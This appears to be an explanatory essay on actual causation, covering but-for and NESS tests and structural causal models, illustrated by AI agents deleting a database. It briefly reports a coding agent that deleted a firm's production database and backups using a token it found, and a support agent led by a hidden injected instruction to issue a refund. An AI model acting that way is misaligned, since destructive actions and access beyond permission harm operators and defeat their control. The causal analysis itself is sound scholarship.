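# Separating what an AI caused from what merely happened around it

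## The question and the causal models used to answer it

Actual causation is the relation between a particular event and a particular outcome it brought about, such as a spark and the fire it started, or a drug and the death of a patient who took it. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have mostly studied it through stories about people. The same problem now arises with AI systems that act on their own. When something goes wrong or right near such a system, people, other programs and ageing hardware are usually active too, so someone has to separate what the system caused from what merely happened around it.

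Suppose a company keeps a customer's database on rented cloud storage, and the data disappear overnight. During routine maintenance that night, an AI agent (a program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal) issues a command that deletes the database. A second agent is working on the same servers and may issue its own deletion command. The disk under the database is failing, and a human supervisor with the authority to halt either agent is on shift.

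Something similar happened on April 24, 2026. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software firm, with a single call to the firm's cloud provider, Railway. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) quotes PocketOS's founder as saying that the agent acted "entirely on its own initiative", but also as blaming "systemic failures". Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's blog, added two contributing factors. The agent had found a long-lived access token on disk, and it used an older route into Railway's system that made deletions take effect immediately, whereas customers who deleted the same thing from the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it.

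Railway got the data back, so the final state of that database shows no loss, although Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a 30-hour outage. In the invented case, the final state does show a loss, but an empty volume looks the same whether the agent's command emptied it or the disk failed an hour earlier. It also looks the same if both agents' commands took effect together (overdetermination), if the first command kept the second from taking effect (preemption), or if the supervisor failed to stop a command that a timely halt would have stopped (omission).

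Logs can narrow down the possible causes of a loss, but only to a point. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a proposal for auditing groups of AI agents, argues that engineers built existing logs for debugging, and that these logs do not establish who wrote an entry, in what order the entries arrived or whether any are missing. Even a perfect log would only list what happened, and finding out what the loss depended on requires considering what would have happened if something had been different.

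### Who needs the answer

An agent also needs to consider what its action will cause before it acts. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) describes a code agent about to run a database migration, where the harm comes from what the command causes one or two steps later. The agent needs a forward model, which predicts the state an action will lead to, so that the agent can reject a harmful action or put off the decision.

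The developer who later trains or repairs the agent has a full transcript and asks the narrower question of which step went wrong. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, gives the example of a customer-support agent that reads a message containing a hidden instruction to refund the customer. The agent finds the order, decides on a refund, makes the payment and sends a polite confirmation. Shah thinks the fault lies in the decision one step before the payment, even though the payment is the more obvious step to blame, because the payment followed mechanically from that decision. A developer who repaired only the payment step would leave the faulty decision in place.

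An investigator has more possible causes to consider. Du and Chen name four parties who ask about the cause. The operator needs to know what to repair, the insurer has to price the loss, the regulator wants an explanation, and the vendor of the suspected component hopes to clear it. Each has some interest in the answer, which is a reason to want a method that others can check. If the matter reaches court, causation is one of several elements of a legal claim, and the court has to rule on it even when the evidence is poor.

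All of these people except the agent's designers are looking back at a single case, so general causal knowledge helps them less than one might expect. *Type and Token Causality* warns that a general tendency, such as *smoking causes cancer*, does not simply carry over to a claim of actual causation, such as the claim that smoking a pack a day for thirty years caused this man's tumour. Similarly, although failing disks tend to lose data, this disk may have kept its data until noon.

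*Pearl on Actual Causation* (Hitchcock, 2021) gives four features of actual causation. It holds between particular events. It depends on what actually happened, so a second agent that might have deleted the database but didn't is not a cause. People usually make claims about it after the fact. These claims matter especially to judgments of moral responsibility and legal liability, which is where much of the confusion arises.

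### Cause, responsibility, blame and liability

"The agent did it" can mean at least four things. The weakest is that the agent's command was a cause of the loss. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) treat this as a threshold that an actor meets by being *a* cause, even if it was not the only or most important one. Failing disks and storms can meet this threshold too.

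"Responsible" is more ambiguous. Sometimes it refers to a job, as when the supervisor is responsible for watching the console. In the formal literature, responsibility is a matter of degree. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, compares an election won 11–0 with one won 6–5. Under the definition of causation Halpern uses, every vote for the winner is a cause of the victory in both elections, yet each of the eleven voters seems less responsible than each of the six, because any one of the six could have changed the result. Moral responsibility is a third meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* points out that a young child can cause an outcome without having the capacities that moral responsibility requires.

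Blame also depends on what the actor knew. In Halpern's example, a doctor's treatment kills a patient. The doctor may be fully responsible for the death, in the sense of having been decisive, but not to blame if the doctor had no idea that the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Halpern adds that legal arguments may depend on what the doctor *should* have known. In the database case, suppose the documentation said that the command affected only a test copy. The command still caused the loss, but whoever relied on the documentation has a defence.

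One can calculate blame in this formal sense for software, given some account of the information it had. Whether it makes sense to *resent* the software is a separate question. Porter and colleagues assume that AI systems cannot be morally responsible, because they are not voluntary actors and cannot choose to act otherwise. They describe the denial of moral agency to AI as the dominant view, but it is contestable, and the account of causation does not depend on it.

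Liability is a legal status. Porter and colleagues consider negligence the branch of the law most relevant to AI. In a common-law country, a negligence claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. If the supervisor left the console at midnight, that may well be a breach, but it did not cause the loss if the deletion took nine seconds and no human could have reacted in time. AI systems are not legal persons, so although the agent's command may cause the loss, only people and companies can be liable for it.

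The sources differ on whether liability always requires causation. Porter and colleagues list causing the harm as a necessary condition, while *What's my role?* (2024) notes that a party can be vicariously responsible without any causal contribution, as an employer can be for an employee's wrongs. These positions are closer than they seem, because the employer is liable only if the employee caused the harm.

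### Structural causal models

Each of these judgments depends on a causal finding, and the standard tool for making such a finding precise is the structural causal model. In Halpern's forest fire example, let *L* be 1 if lightning strikes, *MD* be 1 if an arsonist drops a match, and *FF* be 1 if the forest burns. If either source is enough to start the fire, the equation is *FF* = max(*L*, *MD*). If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, the equation is *FF* = min(*L*, *MD*). The two models contain the same events and differ only in the equation, which represents how the world works.

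A model has two kinds of variable. The *exogenous* variables stand for outside factors that the modeller takes as given, such as the weather or the arsonist's state of mind. Each *endogenous* variable *X* has one equation in the model, a function *F* that gives the value of *X* from the values of the other variables. Halpern considers only models without feedback loops. In those models, once the exogenous variables are set, one can solve the equations in order and get exactly one value for each endogenous variable.

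The equals sign works like an assignment in a programming language. Let *A* be 1 if the agent issues the deletion command and 0 if it does not, and now let *L* be 1 if the customer loses the data. The simplest model of the database case has two equations:

*A* = *U*
*L* = *A*

Here *U* is the outside factor, which is 1 if the agent's instructions, the files it had read and chance led it to issue the command. The second equation means that *A* determines *L*, and it cannot be read in reverse. If an engineer restores the data by hand, *L* becomes 0, but that does not mean the agent never issued the command.

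Setting a variable by hand in this way is an *intervention*. It replaces the variable's own equation with the chosen value and leaves every other equation alone, so it can change only that variable and those downstream of it. In Hitchcock's example, a girl named Suzy throws a rock at a window. If we intervene so that the rock does not hit, the window stays whole, but Suzy still threw the rock and it still flew.

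Causal verdicts depend a good deal on which variables the modeller includes. The two-equation model has no variable for the supervisor, so within it the supervisor's inaction cannot be a cause, however negligent it was. Halpern accepts this. Two people who agree on a definition of causation may still disagree about which model better describes the world, and Halpern counts it as an advantage that the formalism shifts the dispute to the choice of model. But this makes a causal verdict always relative to a model, and it gives a party with something to hide a motive to leave variables out.

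Defining causation with a model that already contains causal information may seem circular. Halpern replies that the equations express only what would follow from interventions, not which of several events was the actual cause. People can agree that either lightning or a match is enough to burn down a forest and still disagree about which of them caused a particular fire.

### A counterfactual in three steps

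A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in this very case had something been different, and it is easy to confuse with a claim about what did happen. *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) illustrates the difference with two sentences about the Kennedy assassination. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did," but few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have." In the first sentence, Kennedy's death is taken as given, so there must have been another killer. The second is about how history would have gone without Oswald's act, and Kennedy might then have lived. An investigator of the lost database needs the first kind of reasoning to work out who sent the command, and the second to work out whether the command made a difference.

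Pearl computes the second kind in three steps, abduction, action and prediction. That night the agent issued the command and the customer lost the data, so *A* = 1 and *L* = 1.

1. Infer the outside factors from what happened. Since *A* = *U* and *A* was 1, *U* was 1.
2. Change the action. Strike out *A* = *U* and write *A* = 0. The outside factor stays at 1.
3. Work out the result. The equation *L* = *A* still stands, so *L* = 0.

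In this model, the customer would have kept the data if the agent had not issued the command. The first step did not affect this result, because *U* appears only in the equation that the second step removes. The first step does matter in a slightly richer model.

Suppose the provider keeps a recoverable copy of the database on four nights out of five (an invented figure), and that the agent could have deleted the database, overwritten it or left it alone. Deleting or overwriting it loses the data if there is no copy that night, but not otherwise. Before the event, the probability that overwriting would lose the data is therefore 0.2. Now suppose the agent deleted the database and the data were lost. In step one, we infer from the loss that there was no copy that night. In step two, we replace the deletion with an overwrite, and in step three we find that the data would certainly still have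 been lost. The counterfactual probability of loss is 1, compared with 0.2 in the forecast, because it takes the actual loss into account.

Designers of self-driving cars face the same gap. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) distinguishes two tasks. The first is to predict the outcome of a different manoeuvre from the earlier footage alone. The second is to predict what that manoeuvre would have led to on the actual occasion, with the other road users moving as they did. This also uses the footage of what followed, to recover the state of the world on that occasion before changing the manoeuvre.

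The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) stresses that the three steps *define* a counterfactual in such a model, and that the answers depend strongly on how the outside factors enter it. The answers are therefore only as reliable as the model's equations, and whether evidence can establish those equations is a separate problem.

### Policies, rewards and language-model agents

The equation *A* = *U* leaves out how the agent came to issue the command. Describing that requires a few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which gives each available action a probability in each situation. A *reward* is a number that scores how well things went, and training adjusts the policy so that the total reward tends to rise.

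A *language-model agent* uses a large language model, a system trained to predict text, as its policy. The model produces text, a surrounding program runs any command in that text, and the result is added to the model's input for the next step. Shah writes such a run as a structural causal model, with a state, an action and a tool result at each step and an outcome score at the end. Because the policy involves chance, the same state may lead to a deletion on one run and a harmless query on the next. If a developer changes the third step and reruns the agent from there with fresh random draws, the later steps may differ each time. The developer therefore has to rerun it many times and gets a probability of loss, whereas the two-equation model gave a 0 or 1.

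## The but-for test and the cases that defeat it

Under the but-for test, an event is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Given a causal model, we can apply the test by removing the event and checking whether the outcome still occurs. *Causation in the Law* (Moore 2024), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes but-for as by far the dominant explicit test of "cause in fact" in Anglo-American criminal law and tort (the law of compensation for harm). A separate requirement, "proximate" cause, excludes remote or freakish results. Moore thinks the but-for test appeals to lawyers because anyone assessing responsibility wants to know whether the act made a difference.

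In a structural causal model, the test becomes an intervention. In Hitchcock's version, *X* = *x* is a but-for cause of *Y* = *y* if two conditions hold:

1. *X* actually has the value *x*, and *Y* actually has the value *y*.
2. There is some other value of *X* such that setting *X* to it by hand would give *Y* a value other than *y*.

The agent's command passes this test in the two-equation model of the lost database, where *L* = *A*. The test also distinguishes a cause from a symptom. Suppose an alarm sounds whenever the agent issues a deletion command. The alarm and the loss always occur together, but silencing the alarm by hand leaves *A* at 1, so the customer still loses the data.

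### A death that treatment could not have prevented

On 1 January 1966, three night watchmen who were vomiting after drinking tea went to a London hospital. The doctor on duty did not examine them, and told the nurse by telephone to send them home to call their own doctors. One of them, Mr Barnett, died of arsenic poisoning about five hours later, and his widow sued. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee* (1968), the court found that the hospital had breached its duty of care but was not liable, because Barnett would have died even if the hospital had admitted him.

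Let *P* be 1 if Barnett drank arsenic, *N* be 1 if the doctor sent him away, and *D* be 1 if he died. If staff could have given an antidote in time, the equation would be *D* = min(*P*, *N*), and the doctor's negligence would pass the but-for test. The judge concluded that they could not have, so the equation is *D* = *P*. Since *N* does not appear in it, changing *N* cannot change *D*. The doctor was equally careless under both equations, and whether his negligence caused the death depended on how quickly an antidote could have reached the patient.

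The widow did not have to prove causation with certainty. The Law Gazette gives the English standard as the balance of probabilities, which means the claimant must show that the patient would more likely than not have fared appreciably better with proper care. Losing a 40 per cent chance of recovery is therefore not enough.

### Lewis and chains of dependence

David Hume gave philosophers much the same test when he wrote of cause and effect that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, built a theory on that remark. The theory compares possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could have gone. The counterfactual "without *c*, *e* would not have occurred" is true if some world that lacks both events is more similar to the actual world than any world that lacks *c* but contains *e*.

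The but-for test depends on judging correctly which possible worlds are closest to the actual one. Suppose a working barometer had shown a higher reading. Lewis counts a world where the barometer is faulty as closer than one where the air pressure is higher, so the pressure does not depend on the reading. Intervening on the reading gives the same result, because the intervention cannot change the reading's causes.

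Lewis holds that dependence of this kind is sufficient for causation but not necessary. One event also causes another if a chain of events connects them and each event in the chain depends on the one before. Lewis added the chains to deal with backups, which defeat the simple test.

### Two agents and one deletion

Suppose the storage service collects deletion requests and carries them out together at 02:00. Both agents have sent a request to delete the customer's database, and either request would have been enough. With *B* for the second agent's command, the equations are:

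*A* = 1
*B* = 1
*L* = max(*A*, *B*)

If we set *A* to 0, *B* is still 1 and the customer still loses the data. The same happens if we set *B* to 0 instead. By the but-for test, neither command caused the loss, although the data would have survived if neither had been issued. This is called overdetermination. A company could benefit from it by running two copies of the same faulty agent, because neither copy's command would count as a cause, whereas a single copy's command would.

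Suppose two fires join and burn down a house, and each was large enough to have done it alone. The but-for test implies that neither fire was a cause, a conclusion that Moore reports the law uniformly rejects. The NESS test, which looks for necessary parts of a sufficient set of conditions, counts both as causes. Lewis set such cases aside in a footnote because he had no firm opinions about them, but courts have to decide the cases brought to them. Dyrkolbotn's *A scalable approach to causal responsibility* cites *Sanders v. American Body Armor*, a Florida case about a protective vest that malfunctioned when its wearer was under fire. Because there were two bullets, the malfunction was not a but-for cause of the death. It would have been one without the first bullet, and that was enough for the court to find factual causation.

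Now suppose the service handles each request as it arrives. The first agent's command empties the volume, and the second agent's command arrives four seconds later and finds nothing to delete. Let *F* be 1 if the first command empties the volume and *G* be 1 if the second one does:

*A* = 1
*B* = 1
*F* = *A*
*G* = min(*B*, 1 − *F*)
*L* = max(*F*, *G*)

On the night, *F* is 1 and *G* is 0. If we set *A* to 0, *F* becomes 0, *G* becomes 1, and the customer loses the data anyway. So the first agent's command fails the test, even though it deleted the data. The second agent's command also fails. That verdict is right, but the test reaches it in the same way as the wrong verdict on the first command.

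This is preemption, and whether any test can give the right answer depends on which variables the modeller includes. Without *F* and *G*, the equations reduce to *L* = max(*A*, *B*), as in the overdetermined case. Hitchcock points out that no definition can separate two candidates that play identical roles in the model. An investigator therefore needs the service's replies to the two commands ("deleted" and "not found") as well as the commands.

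Lewis's chains solve one form of the problem. Suppose the second agent is a standby that issues its command only if the first agent has not, so *B* = 1 − *A*. Let *R* be 1 if the first agent's request is on its way to the service, so *R* = *A* and *L* = max(*R*, *B*). A chain runs from the first agent's command to the loss, because the request depends on the command and the loss depends on the request. If the request had vanished on the way, the standby would still have stayed idle, since the first agent had issued its command, and the data would have survived.

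There is no such chain when both commands are already on their way. If the first command had failed to empty the volume, the second would have emptied it four seconds later, so the loss does not depend on *F*. Lewis came to call this late preemption.

Chains of dependence can also produce causes that nobody would accept. Hitchcock imagines Suzy throwing a rock at a window and Billy blocking the rock. Similarly, suppose an agent issues a deletion command, a guard program blocks it, and the data survive. The block depends on the command, and the data's survival depends on the block, because the command would otherwise have gone through. By Lewis's definition, the deletion command therefore caused the data to survive.

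### The failing disk and the choice of outcome

Suppose instead that the first agent is the only one to issue a command, at 02:00, and that the disk under the database fails at 03:00 for unrelated reasons. Let *K* be 1 if the disk fails, *E* be 1 if the data are gone just after 02:00, and *M* be 1 if they are gone by morning:

*A* = 1
*K* = 1
*E* = *A*
*M* = max(*A*, *K*)

Setting *A* to 0 changes *E* to 0 but leaves *M* at 1. So the agent's command was a but-for cause of the data being gone just after 02:00, but not of it being gone by morning.

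The test does not determine which outcome to ask about. If the customer's payroll was due to run at 02:30, the earlier loss did the damage. If nobody needed the data before nine, the command left the customer no worse off than the disk would have. The agent's operator therefore has a reason to ask whether the data would have been missing in the morning anyway, and the customer has a reason to ask about its loss at 02:00.

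If the outcome is described broadly enough, almost no one counts as its cause under the but-for test. Lewis (2004), in *Causation as Influence*, considers the argument that, since we are all mortal, nothing ever causes a death. Without the hanging, the outlaw Ned Kelly would still have died sooner or later, but it would have been a different death. Likewise, the data in the PocketOS case was recovered, so there is no permanent loss to explain, but an investigator can still ask what caused the outage.

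### Everyone who could have stopped it

The test picks out too few causes when there are two sufficient commands, and too many when someone fails to act. Let *H* be 1 if someone halts the agent in time:

*A* = 1
*H* = 0
*L* = min(*A*, 1 − *H*)

Setting *H* to 1 saves the data, so the failure to halt the agent is a but-for cause of the loss, as is the agent's command. That seems fair to the supervisor, whose job was to watch the console. But suppose an off-duty engineer and a technician at the storage provider could also have halted the agent. Then *H* = max(*H*₁, *H*₂, *H*₃), with one variable for each person, and changing any one of them from 0 to 1 saves the data. All three omissions therefore pass the test, even though the engineer was asleep.

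In Moore's extreme example, the same reasoning implies that the Spanish Armada lost partly because no Martian spaceships came to help it. The supervisor, unlike the engineer, has a duty, but the equations don't represent duties. The law generally imposes no liability for failing to prevent a harm, even when the harm would not have occurred but for the omission. Exceptions include people who have undertaken to help and people who created the danger.

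The verdict reverses if a halt needs two people's approval. Then *H* = min(*H*₁, *H*₂), and if neither approves, changing only one of them to 1 does not halt the agent. Each supervisor can truthfully say that approving the halt would have made no difference, so the but-for test counts neither as a cause, even though both were negligent.

The but-for test can also be too easy to pass. In one of Moore's examples, a railway culpably delays a train, and much later, far down the line, a flood hits it. The train would have missed the flood without the delay, yet few people would say that the delay caused the damage. Every event has many remote conditions of this kind, and they all pass the test.

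### Compared with what?

To work out what would have happened without an act, we have to decide what replaces it. Moore imagines a defendant who destroys a ship's life preserver, after which a sailor drowns for lack of one. In one scenario where she doesn't destroy it, the life preserver is there for someone to throw, and the sailor may live. In another, she leaves it alone because she has already pushed the sailor overboard with nobody else around, and the sailor probably drowns.

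Choosing the closest alternative does not settle whether a command caused the result, because, as Lewis noticed, the smallest change that removes an event may put a near-copy in its place. If the agent had not issued exactly this command, it might have issued the same one a millisecond later, with the same result. Lewis's first remedy is to imagine the event removed entirely, with nothing put in its place. This still leaves open whether the database would have survived, because an agent that chooses its actions one after another may delete it at the next step.

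The choice of alternatives can reverse the verdict even in a very small model. Suppose the agent from the earlier example, which could delete the database, overwrite it or leave it alone, deletes it on a night when there is no recoverable copy. The data would have survived if the agent had left the database alone, but not if it had overwritten it. Hitchcock's definition requires only that *some* alternative would change the outcome, so the deletion passes the test. But if the maintenance instructions required the agent to clear the volume, a modeller might include only the two ways of clearing it. The deletion would then fail the test, and suspicion would shift to whoever wrote the instructions.

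Some philosophers conclude that a causal claim is incomplete until it states what the cause or effect is being compared with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* describes claims that name an alternative to the cause, to the effect, or to both. A claim that names both would be that the agent's deleting the database rather than leaving it alone caused the customer to lose the data rather than keep it. Broadbent (2009), in *Fact and Law in the Causal Inquiry*, proposes a contrastive account of this kind for the law and argues that what counts as a cause in fact is partly a legal question.

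Stating the contrast makes a disagreement easier to see, but one still needs a reason to prefer one contrast to another. Negligence law often supplies that reason. In *Barnett*, the alternative was admission and proper treatment, because the hospital owed the patient both. A legal standard can still leave room for argument, as Moore's discussion of *Berry v. Borough of Sugar Notch* shows. A speeding train arrived just in time for a falling tree to hit it. The train would have escaped at the legal speed, but it would also have escaped by going even faster. Arguably, then, the accident depended on the train's exact speed rather than on the fact that it was speeding.

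### Finer outcomes

Defenders of the test can reply to the cases of two agents by describing the outcome more precisely. Moore finds this approach in the commentary to the Model Penal Code, an American template for criminal statutes. One asks whether, without the defendant's fire, the house would have burned down where, when and how it did, rather than whether it would have burned down at all.

This works for the late command. Without the first agent's command, the customer would have lost the data four seconds later, so the loss at that moment depended on the first command, not the second. The same reasoning explains why the failing disk does not excuse the agent, because the deletion brought the loss forward by an hour.

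Describing the outcome more finely helps much less with the two requests that the service carried out together. Moore thinks that finer descriptions help somewhat with joined fires, presumably because two fires rarely burn a house down in quite the way that one would. But if we remove either request, the service still empties the same volume at the same instant. We could add "deleted on two requests" to the description of the outcome, but that only includes the candidate causes in the effect.

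Timing also can't identify the cause when one order overrides another. In Lewis's example, soldiers obey the senior officer whenever orders conflict. A sergeant and a major shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers advance. Lewis judges that the major's order caused the advance and the sergeant's did not, but the soldiers would still have advanced without the major. A storage service that gives priority to the more privileged of two agents would create the same puzzle.

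The opposite problem is that precisely described outcomes have a vast number of causes. If a full stomach slows a poison, the victim's dinner becomes a cause of the exact death that occurred. A distant planet's gravity very slightly changes the path of Suzy's rock. In the database case, a routine backup job that slows the server by ten milliseconds becomes a cause of the loss at that exact moment.

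Lewis answers that people can ignore negligible differences, and that when the real cause also makes only a small difference, that difference may still be much larger than its rival's. This is plausible for rocks, but suppose the second agent's command was only one millisecond behind the first. The first command then changed the time of the loss by one millisecond, and the backup job changed it by ten. Ranking causes by the size of the difference would put the backup job above the command that deleted the data.

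Lewis eventually replaced the simple test with *influence*: one event influences another if changes in whether, when and how the first occurs would change whether, when and how the second does. This definition distinguishes the privileged agent from the other one. If the privileged agent had asked the service to archive the volume, the service would have archived it, whereas changing the other agent's request would have changed nothing. But the backup job also has some influence, so causation becomes a matter of degree, and someone has to decide how much influence is enough to count as a cause.

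### Larger groups

Defenders can also keep the outcome as it is and test several events together. If we set both *A* and *B* to 0 in the overdetermined case, the customer keeps the data, so the two commands together pass the test. Lewis allows us to call the combination a cause even if it is unclear whether each event in it is one.

People often want to know about the individual members. If different companies run the two agents, each company wants to know whether its own agent was a cause, and a verdict on the pair does not answer that question. The problem gets harder as the group grows. *The law of causation* retells an example from the legal scholar Jane Stapleton, in which twenty people push a bus over a cliff when thirteen could have done it. If twelve could not have, then removing any eight people saves the bus. All 125,970 possible groups of eight therefore pass the but-for test,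 but no single pusher does.

A group can also pass the but-for test because of one member while another contributes nothing. If the agent's command passes alone, for example, then the command and the weather also pass together. Requiring that no smaller part of the group pass by itself excludes the weather, but it does not help with preemption. When the second agent's command arrives four seconds late, neither command passes alone and the two pass together, so the rule keeps both, including the late one, which had nothing left to delete.

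## Causes as necessary parts of a sufficient set: the NESS test

When the storage service carries out two deletion requests together, each is enough to cause the customer's loss, so the loss would still have happened if either one had been missing. The but-for test therefore counts neither request as a cause. Under the NESS test, an alternative, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome.

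John Stuart Mill argued in 1843 that an effect follows from a whole set of conditions, and that people single out one of them as "the cause" to suit their purposes. Wright and Puppe (2016) write in *Causation: Linguistic, Philosophical, Legal and Economic* that Mill assumed only one sufficient set would be present on any occasion. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré recognised in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that there may be several. On their account, a condition can be necessary merely in the sense that "it is required to complete this set", even if another sufficient set was also present.

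Mackie's *Causes and Conditions* (1965) gives the best-known philosophical version. In its example, investigators conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit was not necessary for a fire, because an overturned oil stove could also have started one. Nor was it sufficient, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler above it. The three conditions together were sufficient, but the other two would not have been without the short circuit. Mackie called a cause of this kind an INUS condition, an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*.

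Mackie also held that someone who says *A* caused an outcome often implies that no sufficient condition lacking *A* was present. Neither agent's deletion request meets this requirement, because the other request was present and would have been enough. Mackie's account of particular causes therefore fails in the same case as the but-for test.

Richard Wright, an American legal scholar, built on Hart and Honoré's idea but dropped that requirement. He named the result the NESS test in 1985, for "necessary element of a sufficient set", and restated it in 2011. Ingeborg Puppe had independently proposed much the same test for German criminal law in 1980.

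### The definition

An event *c* was a cause of an outcome *e* if there is a set of conditions, including *c*, such that:

1. every condition in the set actually obtained;
2. the set was sufficient for *e*;
3. the set without *c* was not sufficient for *e*.

The third condition excludes irrelevant facts. If the night's weather is added to a sufficient set, the new set is also sufficient, but the weather fails the condition because the set is sufficient without it. "Necessary" here means necessary for the set to be sufficient, which is weaker than necessary for the outcome. If only one sufficient set was present, the two are equivalent, and the NESS test gives the same result as the but-for test.

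*The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) translates the test into structural equations. A set of values is sufficient for *L* = 1 if the equation for *L* gives 1 whatever values the other variables take. An event is a *direct* cause if it is a necessary element of such a set, and a cause if a chain of direct causes leads from it to the outcome.

### The two agents

For the simultaneous requests, the equation is *L* = max(*A*, *B*). The set containing only *A* = 1 is sufficient for the loss, because *L* is then 1 whatever *B* is. Removing *A* = 1 leaves an empty set, which doesn't guarantee the loss. The first agent's request was therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so was the second's. Under the NESS test, a company can't avoid a finding of causation by running two copies of a faulty agent.

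Wright and Puppe argue that this does not ignore the other request, because leaving a condition out of the set is not the same as supposing that it never happened. One still has to check whether the omitted condition prevented any condition in the set from holding. In the overdetermined case, neither request interfered with the other.

The test can also identify each member of a group as a cause when the group is larger than necessary. Suppose twenty people push a bus over a cliff when only thirteen were needed. Any one of them plus any twelve others would have been sufficient, but those twelve alone would not, so every pusher was a cause.

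Now suppose the second agent's command arrives four seconds after the first has emptied the volume. A command deletes data only if there are data to delete when it arrives. Any sufficient set containing the second command would have to include that condition, which was not met. Wright treats fires the same way. If one fire destroys a house before another reaches it, the later fire belongs to no fully realised sufficient set, because no house was left to burn.

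The equations lead to the same result. The first command was sufficient for *F* = 1, meaning that it emptied the volume, and *F* = 1 was sufficient for the loss, so a chain of direct causes runs from the command to the loss. The second command could have caused the loss only by emptying the volume itself (*G* = 1), but *G* was 0. Only the first command is therefore a cause under the NESS test, while neither was under the but-for test.

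This also changes what an investigator has to find out. Legal scholar Leon Green complained that asking what would have happened otherwise takes "the eye off the ball", because the question should be how the harm actually happened. For the late command, the investigator needs to know whether the volume still held data when the command arrived, but not what the first agent would have done instead of deleting it.

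The result still depends on the choice of alternatives, as it did under the but-for test. If there is no recoverable copy and the modeller allows the agent only to delete or overwrite, the loss occurs either way. The empty set is then sufficient for the loss, so the deletion is not a cause.

### The supervisors who did nothing

The NESS test improves on the but-for test when a halt needs two supervisors' approval and neither gives it. Each supervisor's inaction is sufficient to prevent a halt, and the absence of a halt, together with the agent's command, is sufficient for the loss. Both omissions therefore count as causes, even though either one alone would have prevented the halt.

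If any one of three people could have halted the agent, the NESS test still yields too many causes. Any set of conditions sufficient for no halt must include inaction by the supervisor, the off-duty engineer and the storage technician, because any one of them would have stopped the agent by acting. All three omissions therefore count as causes, as they did under the but-for test. Beckers shows that every but-for cause is also a NESS cause, so in the equations the NESS test can only add to the causes found by the but-for test.

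In *Causation and the Law*, Fumerton and Kress (2001) show how many NESS causes an event can have. A railway switchman fails to pull a switch and two trains collide. His failure was sufficient for the collision only if no one else was there who would have prevented it. Bill Gates was not there monitoring the switchman, so his absence is a NESS cause too. They do not think this refutes the test, because they never expected a purely factual test to decide which causes matter to the law.

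Wright (2014), in *Moore on Causation and Responsibility*, accepts the long list of causes, arguing that omissions and absences are part of every causal chain involving human action. If so, very few human actions cause anything under a theory that excludes omissions and absences. Whether the supervisor had a duty to watch the console is then a separate question about responsibility. This seems right as far as it goes, but it means that an investigator cannot use the NESS test to explain why the supervisor's inaction matters more than the engineer's.

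### What "sufficient" has to mean

The main objection to the test is that its definition is circular. It can be set out in premises:

1. The NESS test defines a cause in terms of conditions that were sufficient for the outcome.
2. If "sufficient" means only that the conditions and the laws of nature together guarantee the outcome, then some events that were not causes pass the test.
3. To exclude those events, "sufficient" must mean *causally* sufficient.
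4. Nobody can explain causal sufficiency without already relying on the idea of causation.
5. So the test presupposes the idea it was supposed to define.

The late command shows why premise 2 is plausible. If the command arrived and the service was working, the volume must have been empty a second later. Either the volume still held the data when the command arrived, in which case the command deleted them, or it was already empty. The deduction holds in both cases and uses the command as a necessary premise, so the command seems to pass the test after all.

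Halpern makes this point with a story that Wright also discusses. Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. Wright says the poison would be a cause only if Pamela was alive when it took effect. But Halpern thinks poisoning and drinking the tea were just as sufficient for her death without that condition, because she dies whether or not she is alive when the poison takes effect.

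Fumerton and Kress give an example in which the preempted event is farther away. A collapsed bridge blocks a river and stops a ship from reaching port, and another bridge farther along the route has also collapsed. Wright says the farther bridge did not cause the delay, because the ship never reached it. Fumerton and Kress reply that one can deduce that the ship will not arrive just from knowing that its only route is blocked somewhere ahead.

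An effect can even be part of a set of conditions that guarantees its cause. The length of a flagpole's shadow and the angle of the sun together guarantee the pole's height, but the shadow does not cause the pole to be that tall.

Wright accepts premise 3 in his reply. In his 2011 restatement, which Beckers quotes at length, a set is causally sufficient if it meets all the conditions in the "if" part of a causal law whose "then" part is the outcome. Causal laws have a direction, which rules out the shadow as a cause. Each law also describes a particular way of bringing about an outcome. A person who has drunk a poison with no antidote is certain to die within hours, but if someone beheads her first, the events meet all the conditions of the law for death by bleeding but not those of the law for death by poisoning. In the database case, the law for deletion by command requires data to be present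 when the command arrives.

Fumerton and Kress think Wright must explain what makes a law causal. He must either do so without mentioning causation, which they say no philosopher has managed, or come close to defining causation as causation. Halpern objects, more practically, that Wright does not define a causal law or say when one is "relevant". Halpern also asks how much the "if" part of such a law must include. It must include that Pamela is not immune to the poison, and perhaps also that nobody gives her an antidote within five minutes.

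Structural equations supply much of what is missing. Pearl objected that logical necessity and sufficiency could not adequately express the idea behind NESS, and proposed equations instead. Beckers argues that an equation combines the causal laws that determine a variable. For example, *L* = max(*A*, *B*) combines the law that the first agent's request deletes the data and the law that the second agent's does. An equation has a direction and states which conditions matter, and the modeller decides where the list of conditions ends. Wright is sceptical of this approach because of its association with counterfactual theories, but Beckers replies that one can use the equations without accepting those theories.

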